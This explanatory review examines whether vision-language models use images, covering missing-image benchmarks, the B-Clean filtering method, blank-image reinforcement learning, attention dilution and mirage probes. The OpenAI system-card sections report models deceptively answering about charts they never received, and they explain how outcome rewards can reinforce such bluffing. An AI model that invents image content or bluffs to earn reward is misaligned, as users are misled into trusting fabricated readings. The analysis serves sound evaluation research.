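The comparison with radiologists is uneven because the small model was trained on 100,000 questions in the same style, while the radiologists were presumably relying on the X-rays and their medical training. The result is strong evidence that a high score on ReXVQA doesn't require vision, but it provides little evidence about whether the frontier models, which did receive the X-rays, used them.

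It does matter for reinforcement learning, though, because a model trained on questions like these with an outcome reward could earn most of the reward without learning to read an X-ray.

### Telling the model that the image is missing

Benchmark designers often look for questions that a model can guess without seeing the image. They remove the image, tell the model it is gone and ask for a best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without saying so, using GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three when the prompt mentioned the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. Such an uneven split would be very unlikely if the instruction made no difference.

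They conclude that the model works in two ways. When it has registered that the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from what the question says. Otherwise, it also draws on hidden patterns that it doesn't use when it is openly guessing.

However, the instruction changed more than the information GPT-5.1 had about the image. It also told the model to guess and write down a reason, and it came after a prompt that still told the model to answer from the provided image. Any of these could reduce accuracy. If GPT-5.1 had memorized some of the test questions, an unfamiliar prompt format might also make the answers harder to retrieve. Researchers would need evidence from the model's internal states to confirm that it has two separate ways of working, and those who ran the test describe their explanation as an inference.

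Under any of these explanations, asking a model to guess identifies fewer of the questions it can answer without the image, so a benchmark whose designers filtered out such questions this way may still contain many of them.

### Removing the guessable questions

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for repairing existing benchmarks. Each model being compared first answers every question without the image. The researchers then discard any question that at least one model got right and test all the models on the rest with the images. They can also train a text-only model on the discarded questions and remove any remaining questions it answers correctly.

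They applied the main steps to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which removed about three-quarters of each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

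B-Clean may have removed many of these questions only because a model guessed correctly. If three models guessed at random and independently, at least one would be right on 58% of four-option questions and 49% of five-option questions. B-Clean would discard all of those, even if their text contained no clues to the answer. Adding more models would shrink the benchmark further. The large share of discarded questions therefore does not measure how many were flawed, and Asadi and colleagues caution that it does not necessarily reflect poor quality.

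The questions that remain are also a biased sample, because B-Clean removes those whose text suggests the right answer and keeps those whose text suggests a wrong one. On the cleaned MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 answered 37 of 240 questions correctly, fewer than the 48 expected from chance. A model would do badly on such a set if it relied partly on the text, or if it used the images but could not interpret them well. Some of the remaining questions may also be wrong in the answer key.

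The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, which Asadi and colleagues take as a sign that guessing had inflated some of the original scores. Both changes involve GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ended up 1.1 points apart on MMMU-Pro and 2 points apart on MedXpertQA-MM. With only 428 and 514 questions left, those gaps could be due to chance.

### Answering without an image and ignoring one

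A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it has one. A person who knows the capital of France would say "Paris" with or without a map, so the answer wouldn't show whether they had looked at the map. High scores without images can come from guessable questions alone, and Asadi and colleagues explicitly do not claim that models never use images.

The results on the cleaned MMMU-Pro benchmark include evidence that models do use the images. Without the image, none of the three models answered any of the 428 remaining questions correctly, but with it they answered between 67% and 73% correctly. The models' answers vary from run to run, so they would get some of these questions right on a second attempt without images, but luck seems unlikely to account for two-thirds of them. A second run on these questions without images would measure how much of the gain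 is due to luck.

These models seem to use images when they need them on MMMU-Pro, but the results on the cleaned MicroVQA don't support the same conclusion. When a model can answer a question with or without the image, neither result shows what it relied on. To find out, researchers need to give the model a different image and check whether the answer changes to match, as *HallusionBench* does with edited pictures.

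### Charts that OpenAI removed

OpenAI has used missing images to test the honesty of its reasoning models. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it removed all the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers, and measured the percentage of responses that a classifier labelled deceptive. The rate was 87% for o3, its previous reasoning model, and 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

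OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for this kind of situation by giving it tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks without the necessary access, some involved broken tools, and others were requests from which OpenAI had removed important content. OpenAI gives a question about an unavailable image as an example of such a request.

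A calculation with GRPO shows why this reward matters. Suppose a model samples four answers to a question about a missing chart. One admits there is no chart, and the other three give numbers, one of which happens to be correct. Under a plain outcome reward, the correct guess gets an advantage of +1.73, while the admission gets −0.58, the same as the two wrong guesses. If the checker rewards only the admission, the admission gets +1.73 and every guess gets −0.58. OpenAI may use a different algorithm, but any method that makes rewarded answers more likely would push the model in the same direction.

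OpenAI also names reinforcement learning as a possible source of the problem, because a model that bluffs successfully can earn a high reward. The drop from 87% for o3 to 9% for GPT-5 is consistent with the idea that a different reward can reverse this tendency. It doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the models differ in other ways and OpenAI gives no result for GPT-5 without the special training.

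The improvement may also be narrow. Deception fell by 64% on coding tasks and by 82% with broken browsing tools, two other settings included in OpenAI's training. AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark, tests whether a model declines to answer unanswerable or poorly specified questions. The share of such questions that the model declined to answer rose only from 44% to 53%. The scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but the model seems to have improved most where the test resembled the training.

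The result did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports two versions of the test. The strict version includes output requirements, such as an instruction to reply with only an integer, and the lenient version relaxes them.

| Model | Published | Deception rate with charts missing |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | August 2025 | 87% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | August 2025 | 9% |
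| GPT-5.1 Thinking | December 2025 | 34.3% (strict), 34.1% (lenient) |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 88.8% (strict), 54% (lenient) |

OpenAI attributes the increase in GPT-5.2 partly to the strict format. A model told to reply with only an integer can't also explain that the chart is missing, and GPT-5.2 tended to follow the instruction. This is a reasonable defence of some of the answers. But GPT-5.1 was given the same conflicting demands, and its rate was practically the same with the strict and lenient formats. Even with the lenient format, the rate rose by 20 points from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, so the strict format can explain at most about two-thirds of the 54.5-point rise in the strict version.

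A bare integer also differs from the detailed inventions in Phantom-0, because it describes nothing and may be a guess. Someone who asked the model to read a chart would still assume the number came from the chart, and would have no way to notice the mistake.

Figures from the August and December cards may not be comparable. OpenAI described the measure in August as the share of responses classified as deceptive, and in December as whether the model attempts an answer. The prompts or the grader may have changed as well. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that changes in graders and datasets make scores from separate cards hard to compare, though it was discussing a different set of tests. The drop from o3 to GPT-5 and the rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 are each reported within a single card. The apparent rise from 9% for GPT-5 to 34% for GPT-5.1 combines figures from two cards,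 so a change in the test could explain some or all of it.

The 9% for GPT-5 is also far below the rates above 60% that Asadi and colleagues report from tests that included GPT-5. Phantom-0 asks about many kinds of image besides charts, and its judge counts any reply that neither admits the image is missing nor expresses doubt. The researchers also tested some models with little or no reasoning, while OpenAI's figure is for the reasoning version. A low rate on one missing-image test therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

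### Factual errors and missing-image answers

The tests of GPT-5.2 also show that visual failures can increase when factual errors do not. OpenAI measured factual errors on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, using a grading model with web access. GPT-5.2 Thinking did as well as its predecessors or slightly better. With browsing on, its error rate was below 1% in all five subject areas OpenAI examined, including finance and law. But the missing-image rate rose from 34% for GPT-5.1 to 54% or 89% for GPT-5.2.

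A developer that tracked only factual errors would have seen a small improvement and missed the change in the missing-image rate. The two measures don't always diverge, since from o3 to GPT-5 the share of factual claims with an error fell by 65% and the missing-image rate also fell sharply. One would expect this mixed pattern if the two failures have partly different causes. Browsing can correct a wrong date but can't restore a missing chart, and training a model to follow format instructions more strictly could make it answer without the chart but not affect how well it recalls dates.

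The missing-image test measures only how readily GPT-5.2 answers when it has no image to look at, which is one kind of visual failure. The model may still read the charts it receives as well as GPT-5.1 does, or better. It also did not become more deceptive in general, since OpenAI found deceptive behavior in 1.6% of cases in samples of real traffic, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1.

OpenAI has published several system cards since then, but they don't show how performance on missing images has changed. The safety evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) don't include a missing-image test. Nor is there one in the vision and hallucination sections of the GPT-5.6 card or OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The vision tests in all four measure how models respond to disallowed requests that combine text and images. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also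 reran past conversations to estimate how often the model would misbehave in ChatGPT, but it left out conversations with images.

Three of these cards, by contrast, cover factual accuracy. OpenAI found that individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those by GPT-5.4, in conversations where users had flagged errors. It also reports slightly fewer factual errors for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5, and substantially fewer for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. After GPT-5.2, these gains can't be taken as a sign that the models have also become better at noticing a missing image.

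The test of GPT-6 Astra that comes closest to removing an image gives the model a task that normally needs a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and checks whether the model's final message discloses this. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra failed a tenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but tests with broken tools are a poor guide to how a model handles missing images. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 browsing tools that returned errors, their deception rates were similar, at 9.4% and 9.1%, but the rate with missing charts rose steeply from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2.

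## Experiments that train models on blank or wrong images

To find out what a model learns from images during reinforcement learning, researchers can blank or swap the images during training, restore them for the test, and compare the result with normal training. If the model improves as much with blank images as with real ones, it probably didn't need the real ones to improve. Removing the images only from the test shows how many questions the model can answer without them, but not what it learned from them during training.

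Zhang, Peng and colleagues ran this experiment on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. They trained the models with GRPO on Geometry3K, a set of about 3,000 geometry problems with diagrams, of which 2,100 are for training. Besides a normal run, each model had three runs with corrupted data:

- In the blank-image run, a blank picture replaced every diagram.
- In the random-image run, each problem came with a diagram picked at random from the dataset, so the text and the picture no longer matched.
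- In the text-removal run, a program deleted the conditions and the question from the text. If it couldn't find them, it deleted all the text and left a general instruction to answer step by step.

The reward still depended on the correct answer to the original problem. Zhang and colleagues then tested every model on the intact text and images of four visual mathematics benchmarks: MathVision, MathVerse, MathVista and WeMath.

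### Gains from corrupted data

| Training on Geometry3K | 3B average | Gain over base | 7B average | Gain over base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.72 | | 50.89 | |
| Normal | 44.74 | +5.02 | 53.52 | +2.63 |
| Blank images | 42.25 | +2.53 | 53.15 | +2.26 |
| Random images | 42.45 | +2.73 | 54.23 | +3.34 |
| Text removed | 42.34 | +2.62 | 53.51 | +2.62 |

All the runs with corrupted images improved on the base model. Blank images produced about half of the normal gain with the smaller model and about 86% of it with the larger one. With the larger model, random images did better than the correct ones, but only by 0.71 points, which could easily be chance because there is one score per model.

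On average, the larger model gained slightly less from training on blank images than the smaller one did, which doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that larger models benefit more from hallucinated reasoning. The larger model's blank-image gain is a higher share of its gain from normal training because normal training helped it only about half as much as it helped the smaller model. Two other training sets, MMR1-V0 (7,000 visual mathematics problems) and CLEVR (questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects), show the same pattern.

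| Training set | 3B normal | 3B blank | 7B normal | 7B blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | +5.02 | +2.53 | +2.63 | +2.26 |
| MMR1-V0 | +8.51 | +7.06 | +4.42 | +3.90 |
| CLEVR | +3.52 | +2.52 | +1.04 | +1.48 |

The smaller model gained 2.5 points on mathematics benchmarks after training on CLEVR questions with blank images. This is hard to explain if blank-image training teaches mathematics, because a question about how many red cubes there are gives the model almost nothing to reason about without the picture. The model may have learned something more general, such as how to set out and finish an answer.

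### How a useless image can lead to a reward

Before training, the smaller model answered 7.6% of Geometry3K questions correctly with blank images, and the larger one 9.7%. If each answer in a group of five sampled for the same question had a 7.6% chance of being right, about a third of the groups would contain at least one right answer. The actual share is probably lower, because the right answers will be concentrated on the questions that are easiest to guess. When a group has only one right answer, that answer gets a large advantage.

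A model can answer correctly without the diagram if the text contains everything it needs, as when it gives a circle's radius and asks for the area. The rewarded reasoning is then sound and doesn't depend on the image. The model can also invent a diagram that happens to give the right answer. If the text says only "Find *x*", a model that imagines a triangle with angles of 50° and 70° will answer 60, which is a common answer in geometry exercises. If 60 is correct, GRPO reinforces the invented angles along with the answer, as with answer 2 in the triangle example.

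Zhang and colleagues suggest that enough of the rewarded chains contain good textual reasoning for the model to learn from them, while training discourages or ignores most of the bad ones. This is plausible, but they give only one example and don't count how many rewarded chains contain good reasoning. They also don't check the trained models' chains for invented details, so the experiment doesn't show whether blank-image training makes a model hallucinate more when it has a real image.

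The researchers also expected training without the question text to work better than it did. Many geometry diagrams include the given values and mark the unknown, so the model could often have solved the problem from the picture. Yet this training did no better than training with blank images, which they take as a sign that the training makes poor use of visual information. But some problems are unanswerable without the question, and a model trained this way gets little practice in combining text with a diagram, which the benchmarks require.

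### Whether training makes models rely more on text

Zhang and colleagues also claim that current reinforcement learning makes models rely more on textual priors. Their best evidence comes from MathVerse, which presents each problem in several versions that put more or less of the information in the text. Normal GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 4.95 percentage points on the "text dominant" version and by 1.65 points on the "vision dominant" one. Each version has 788 problems, so those gains amount to 39 and 13 problems.

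Most of normal GRPO's 4.95-point gain on the text-dominant version appeared only when the model had the image. When Zhang and colleagues blanked the images at test time, GRPO raised accuracy on that version by only 1.77 points, from 50.51% to 52.28%. A larger gain on text-heavy questions therefore doesn't mean that the model has stopped using the picture.

The results on all four benchmarks also count against the claim. If training made a model rely more on text, it should keep a larger share of its accuracy when the images are blank:

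| Model | Accuracy with images | Accuracy with blank images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 39.72 | 23.82 | 60.0% |
| 3B, normal GRPO | 44.74 | 26.12 | 58.4% |
| 3B, GRPO on blank images | 42.25 | 25.45 | 60.2% |
| 7B base | 50.89 | 29.20 | 57.4% |
| 7B, normal GRPO | 53.52 | 30.68 | 57.3% |
| 7B, GRPO on blank images | 53.15 | 31.54 | 59.3% |

The share kept barely changes with normal training. This share isn't corrected for lucky guesses, but even after subtracting a chance level of, say, 15% from every score, normal training raises it by only 1.7 points in the smaller model and 1.1 points in the larger one. Blank-image training raises the uncorrected share by up to 2 points, which is also small for a single run.

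These results show that a model can improve without training images, but not that normal training makes it rely less on images when it answers. The averages could still hide opposite changes on different kinds of question.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that images can hinder smaller models, because the 3-billion-parameter base model scored 18.91% on MathVision without images and 18.19% with them. The difference is about 22 of MathVision's 3,040 problems, which is within sampling error.

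### A repeat with several runs

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, with three runs per condition for the smaller model. They also used Qwen2.5-VL and Geometry3K, but tested on 601 held-out Geometry3K questions instead of other benchmarks. The 3-billion-parameter base model answered 17.5% of them correctly. Normal training added an average of 23.8 percentage points, training on grey images added 12.5, and training with no image added 13.7.

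Grey images produced 52% of the gain from real images, close to the 50% in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Individual runs gained between 10.6 and 13.6 points with grey images and between 22.3 and 24.8 with real ones. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain either the gain from grey images or its shortfall. But runs with the same setup differed by up to 3 points, so a small difference between single runs is weak evidence of a real effect.

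For the 7-billion-parameter model, training on grey images produced 78% of the normal gain, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 92%. That interval covers variation between test questions but not between training runs, because each condition was run only once. On this test, the larger model gained 19.3 points from grey images, more than the smaller one, so the effect of model size seems to depend on the test.

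The smaller model's gains almost disappeared when it was tested without images, with normal training improving accuracy by 3.6 points and grey-image training by 3.2. The model trained on grey images had therefore become better at answering questions with pictures, even though it had seen none in training. Presumably it had learned to make better use of what it could already extract from an image, rather than to answer from the text alone.

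### Which visual skills improved

Ye and colleagues then tested particual visual skills with pairs of plots. Each pair shares a question, but the plots differ in one detail that changes the right answer. A model scores only if it answers both correctly, so one that ignores the image and always gives the same answer scores zero.

In one task, the plot marks a location and the model reads off its value. The smaller model improved by 14.3 points after normal training and by 13.8 after training on grey images. In a second task, the model has to find a named point and give its coordinate. Normal training raised the smaller model's score by 1.8 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and grey-image training lowered it by 2.8. So the smaller model clearly improved only on the task where grey-image training helped almost as much as normal training. The larger model improved by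 3.5 points on the second task after normal training, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. After grey-image training it improved by 1.2 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

After training on grey images, each of the three runs failed between 45 and 51 pairs that the base model had solved. All three failed 40 of the same pairs, and they gave the same wrong answer on 39 of those. The most common mistake was to answer 1 when the coordinate was −1. Models trained on real images often gave the same wrong answers, so the training images are unlikely to be the cause.

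Perception can also get worse during longer training on real images. Ye and colleagues trained the smaller model for 400 steps on real diagrams, and this time also trained the vision encoder. In two runs, accuracy on Geometry3K rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%, while accuracy at finding named points rose slightly from the base model's 45.5%, then fell to 40.7% and 41.3%. A model's mathematics score can therefore more than double while it gets worse at a simple reading task. The long runs differed from the earlier ones in several ways, so it is unclear which change caused the decline.

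### Learning the answer format

A model can also score higher by learning to put its answer where the checker looks for it. It would learn this just as well from blank images as from real ones. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much this affects the scores of text-only models. Lyu scored the outputs of four published pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each pair consisting of a base model and the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Lyu scored each output twice, first with answer-reading programs copied from public code, most of which look for the answer in a box command, and then with a program that also accepts an answer stated in a sentence.

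On multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0 with the second program, so 82% of the gain came from a change in format. The figure was 77% when language models read the responses independently. The format effect was close to zero for free-form mathematics with programs that read only boxed answers, because both models already boxed nearly all their answers. It was also almost absent in a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with another method.

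These results suggest that format could explain part of the gains that Zhang and colleagues found, but not how much, since the models and benchmarks differ. Scoring the same outputs with a second answer-reading program would be an easy way to find out.

Ye and colleagues' program could read the smaller base model's answers to 497 of the 601 questions. On these questions, grey-image training still produced 51% of the normal gain. The other 104 questions made up 17% of the test but contributed about a third of the total gain from grey images. So format probably explains some of the gain from training without images, but not most of it. This split is only a rough guide, because the base model may also have failed to solve the problems for which it gave no readable answer.

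*SeePhys Pro* (2026), a study of physics problems with diagrams, also found gains from reinforcement learning without usable images, both in physics and on two mathematics benchmarks. The gains shrank as the researchers deleted more of the training text. Deleting only the numbers, the answer options or the formulas could reduce the gains, but usually didn't eliminate them. The researchers also examined training after the model had mastered the answer format. The paper concludes that the models learn mainly from cues left in the text. This fits the results better than the explanation that models learn only the answer format, but deleting text also makes right answers rarer, so the models get less reward to learn from.

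### Text-heavy benchmarks

Benchmarks that give most of the information in words could hide a benefit from training on real images. Zhang and colleagues found that, with blank images, the larger base model kept 92% of its accuracy on the text-dominant version of MathVerse and 52% on the vision-dominant version. Ye and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested the untrained 3-billion-parameter model without the images. After allowing for chance, it kept 66% of its accuracy on MathVerse's multiple-choice questions, but only 23% on MathVista's free-form questions.

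If this were the whole explanation, training on real images should have a clear advantage on the vision-dominant questions. Blank-image training raised scores on these by 1.40 points and normal training by 1.65, a difference of two problems out of 788. Both gains are too small for the comparison to settle the question, but they suggest that Geometry3K taught the larger model little about reading diagrams, with or without its images.

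### Reinforcement learning on text alone

A stronger version of the blank-image experiment trains a vision-language model on problems that never had images. The French AI company Mistral did this in *Magistral* (2025), training multimodal models by reinforcement learning on text alone. The models' visual performance improved, although Mistral had expected it to suffer. Scores rose by 5 points on MMMU, 4.4 points on the standard version of the harder MMMU-Pro, and 12 points on a version of MMMU-Pro that puts the question inside the image.

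The models improved even though their training gave them nothing visual to learn from, so a higher score on a visual benchmark is weak evidence of visual learning. The improvement was greatest on scientific questions that require textual reasoning, so it doesn't show that the models perceived images more accurately.

*Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model* (2025) tested whether skills learned from text carry over to images and found limited transfer. On a task about the areas of shapes, reinforcement learning on text alone raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy with images from 20.8% to 28.0%, far below its accuracy on the same kind of problem in words.

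Training on text also affects a model's reasoning differently from training on images. *LMM-R1* (2025) compared them in a 3-billion-parameter model. After 120 training steps on text, the model gave longer responses, with more reasoning steps and explicit formulas. Its responses were shorter after 120 training steps on images, where it identified the visual elements and answered with little reasoning.

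Training on visual problems can make models worse at text-only reasoning. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) found that models scored lower on two text-only mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500, after such training, and *LMM-R1* also reports a decline in text-only reasoning after training on images. These results count against Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that reinforcement learning on images mainly strengthens the language model's own reasoning, because stronger reasoning should also help with problems that have no images. The models must therefore be learning something at least partly specific to questions with images, or to the style of answer those questions call for.

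*What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) separates perception from reasoning more directly, by giving models the same information once as a diagram and once as a written description. When a model had first been fine-tuned well on text, reinforcement learning on images mainly improved its perception. Without that fine-tuning, both skills improved modestly. Models that already reason well may therefore learn more from the images. If so, blank-image results from weaker models would be a poor guide to what stronger models learn.

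### Random rewards

Some language models improve even when the reward has nothing to do with the answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward checkers, describes an experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a text-only model. Training with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

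One explanation is that Qwen's models had seen the test questions before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorization in Qwen3-8B. Another explanation is that the clipping in GRPO amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studied this effect on data that it argues did not overlap with Qwen's training data. The gains may also look larger than they are because the starting score is too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat template substantially reduced the accuracy of Qwen's base models, so part of any gain may come from recovering from an unfamiliar prompt.

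The most extreme experiment, in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), also replaced the questions. An intermediate version of OLMo-2 trained on strings of random tokens, with rewards assigned by coin toss. As long as the prompt still included an instruction to solve the mathematics problem, accuracy on real questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the training must have made an existing ability easier to use.

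Unlike random rewards, the rewards in blank-image training depend on the correct answer. The random-reward experiments also used text-only models. Still, Qwen2.5-VL's language model started from Qwen2.5, and the gain from training on CLEVR with blank images is what one would expect if training brings out abilities the model already has. Researchers could test this by combining blank images with random rewards. If the gain stayed the same, the model couldn't have been learning from the text of the problems either.

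### A task that requires the image

Ye and colleagues argue that models learn without images because many training questions can be answered without them. To test this, they built questions that require the image. Each comes with a plot of labelled points and asks, for example, for the *x*-coordinate of the lowest point, without naming that point in the text. Without the image, the 7-billion-parameter base model answered only 0.3% of the training questions correctly.

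They trained this model for 30 steps on plots with 8 or 12 points and tested it on new plots with 20. Training on real images raised accuracy from 42.5% to 74.0%, while training on grey images lowered it slightly, to 38.5%. Across four pairs of runs, accuracy was an average of 35 percentage points higher after training on real images than on grey ones. The grey-image runs also test the format explanation, because part of their reward was for format. In the first of these runs, the model's format score rose from 87% to 100% but its accuracy didn't improve, so learning the format alone didn't help here, though the base model may have had little left to learn about it.

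The design of the grey-image experiment partly explains why training failed, since a model that almost never answers correctly has almost no correct answers to learn from. Another experiment by Ye and colleagues avoids this problem by keeping the real images and adding a caption to each training prompt that gave the model enough information to work out the answer. By the end of training, the model answered 97–99% of the training questions correctly, as did models trained without captions. But when tested on the 20-point plots without captions, its accuracy had risen by only 12.0 percentage points, compared with 32.3 for models trained on the images alone.

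## Measurements of attention and internal states

Training on blank images shows how much a model needed its training images, but not whether it attends to an image while it reasons. Researchers can examine this more directly in open models by recording the attention weights and hidden states for each token. Several groups have found that attention to the image declines as the chain of thought grows, and some of them attribute hallucination to this decline. However, part of the decline occurs because attention weights sum to one, so each added text token takes a share of the total.

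### What an attention share measures

Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, which perform the same operation with different learned parameters. At each token position, a head's attention weights add up to one, and the image's attention share is the part that falls on image tokens. Researchers usually average this share over heads, then compare it across layers or positions in the chain of thought.

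The average share of attention on the image can hide large differences between heads. If one head in a layer of 28 puts 90% of its weight on the image and the others put 1% there, the average is about 4%, yet that one head may supply all the visual detail the model needs. The share also leaves out image information that the model has already put into text. A model that has written "the angles are 50° and 60°" can finish the problem from its own text, so low attention to the image late in a chain isn't necessarily a fault. High attention doesn't guarantee a correct reading either, since a model can attend to the right label and misread it.

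### How longer text dilutes attention

Suppose an image takes up 1,000 tokens and the model spreads its attention evenly. The image gets 91% of the attention beside 100 text tokens and 33% beside 2,000. The model's habits haven't changed, but the same total weight now covers more text. The decline is steeper if the model favors text to begin with:

| Text tokens | Image share if all tokens get equal weight | Image share if a text token gets ten times the weight of an image token |
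|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | 50% |
| 500 | 67% | 17% |
| 2,000 | 33% | 5% |

Researchers can correct for this by comparing the average image token with the average text token:

relative attention = (image share / number of image tokens) ÷ (text share / number of text tokens)

This value stays at 1 throughout the middle column and at 0.1 throughout the right column. If it falls as the reasoning chain grows, the model is giving each image token less weight relative to the text.

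None of the attention measurements below includes this kind of correction. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, scale the attention weights to add up to one at each step, but this doesn't correct for dilution, which occurs when a fixed total is spread over more tokens. Two studies avoid the problem by also measuring something else. Ma and colleagues calculate an uncertainty score from the image tokens alone, and Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, remove the image partway through the reasoning.

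### Reasoning and non-reasoning models

Liu and colleagues compared how a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model divide their attention among image tokens, the user's instruction and the system prompt. The non-reasoning model's attention to the image stayed fairly high and stable from the early layers to the middle ones. The reasoning model's attention to the image was low throughout and fell further in the deeper layers, while the instruction received more. In heat maps, the non-reasoning model's attention was concentrated on the relevant parts of the image, while the reasoning model's was spread thinly across it. Fang and colleagues also found that reasoning models attend less to the image than their base model does.

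Liu and colleagues then used latent state steering to make the reasoning model think for longer. Attention to the image fell and attention to the instruction rose. In one example, the model correctly found a grey wall after reasoning normally. When they lengthened its reasoning, its attention moved from the image towards the end of the question.

The image and the instruction each have a fixed number of tokens, so if a longer chain only diluted attention, both shares should fall in the same proportion. The rise in attention to the instruction therefore suggests a real change in what the model attends to, unless the researchers counted the model's own text as instruction. They may have done so, since they name no separate category for that text.

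The steering makes it hard to tell whether the length of the reasoning chain caused the shift in attention. It edits the hidden states from which the model computes its attention weights, so it could have shifted attention directly.

### Early and late attention

Wang, Xiong and colleagues measured attention during responses on four benchmarks that depend on images, including one on counting objects. Attention to the image rose at first and then declined. Dilution would make it fall from the start, so the rise reflects a real shift of attention towards the image. At its peak, this attention was also on the right regions. The later decline is consistent with dilution.

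Attention faded in Qwen2.5-VL-7B before the study applied any reinforcement learning. This supports Ma and colleagues' objection that fading attention is too general to explain what is distinctive about reasoning models. Reinforcement learning could still make the fading worse, but showing that would require comparing outputs of equal length from before and after training.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues measured what they call "temporal visual forgetting" by dividing attention to the image late in the response by attention to it early on. The ratio averaged 0.680 for correct answers and 0.532 for incorrect ones, so attention to the image declined more when the model was wrong.

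Response length could account for this gap. Suppose a model always gives a text token five times the weight of an image token, and its input contains 1,000 image tokens and a 100-token question. If "early" and "late" mean the first and second halves of the response, the model's ratio is 0.68 for a 350-token response and 0.53 for an 800-token one. Incorrect responses a little over twice as long as correct ones would therefore be enough to produce the whole difference. Models often write more on hard questions, which they also get wrong more often, and the paper doesn't describe matching responses by length for this comparison.

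Ma and colleagues report a result that dilution can't explain. When R1-OneVision wrote its final answer, less than 4% of its attention went to the image and the rest to its chain of thought, not counting attention to the system prompt and the instruction. With 1,000 image tokens and a 300-token chain, evenly spread attention would give the image 77%. For the image to get 4%, the average image token must get about one-eightieth as much attention as the average chain token.

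A model has good reason to use its reasoning when it writes the answer, so this strong preference for text does harm only if the reasoning is wrong. Hallucination rates in the chain and the answer had a correlation above 0.96, and Ma and colleagues conclude that errors pass from the chain to the answer through attention. But a difficult image could also cause errors in both, as it could in Fang and colleagues' study. To separate the two explanations, researchers could block the answer's attention to an invented object in the chain and check whether the object still appears in the answer.

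### Predicting mirages from hidden states

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of ungrounded answers in models' hidden states. Asadi and colleagues had studied mirages, in which models describe images they never received, and *Mirage Probes* extends this work to cases where the image is present. The researchers used a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's internal activations. If a linear probe succeeds, the activations contain information related to the label in an easily readable form.

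They asked each question with and without its image and labelled the response given with the image:

- A response is "mirage-like" if the model gives the same answer without the image, in similar words. The word counts of the two responses must have a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means identical proportions and 0 means no words in common.
- A response is "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model says that it can't answer or is uncertain because the image is missing.

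They left out cases in which the model invented an image but gave a different answer or used different wording, because the model might have either used the real image or produced a different mirage.

The labels are a rough guide to whether a model used its image. Suppose a model correctly identifies pneumonia in an X-ray and gives the same diagnosis when the X-ray is missing. If the two responses are worded similarly, the first is labeled mirage-like, even though it may have been based on the X-ray. Ben-Levi and colleagues call the label a "behavioral proxy". Strictly speaking, the probe predicts how the model would respond without the image.

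A probe could also predict the label by recognising the topic or style of a question. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each question four times. If the wordings led to responses with both labels, they took one response with each label to form a pair with the same image and nearly the same question. As a further control, they trained a Naive Bayes classifier to predict the label from the words and two-word phrases in the response.

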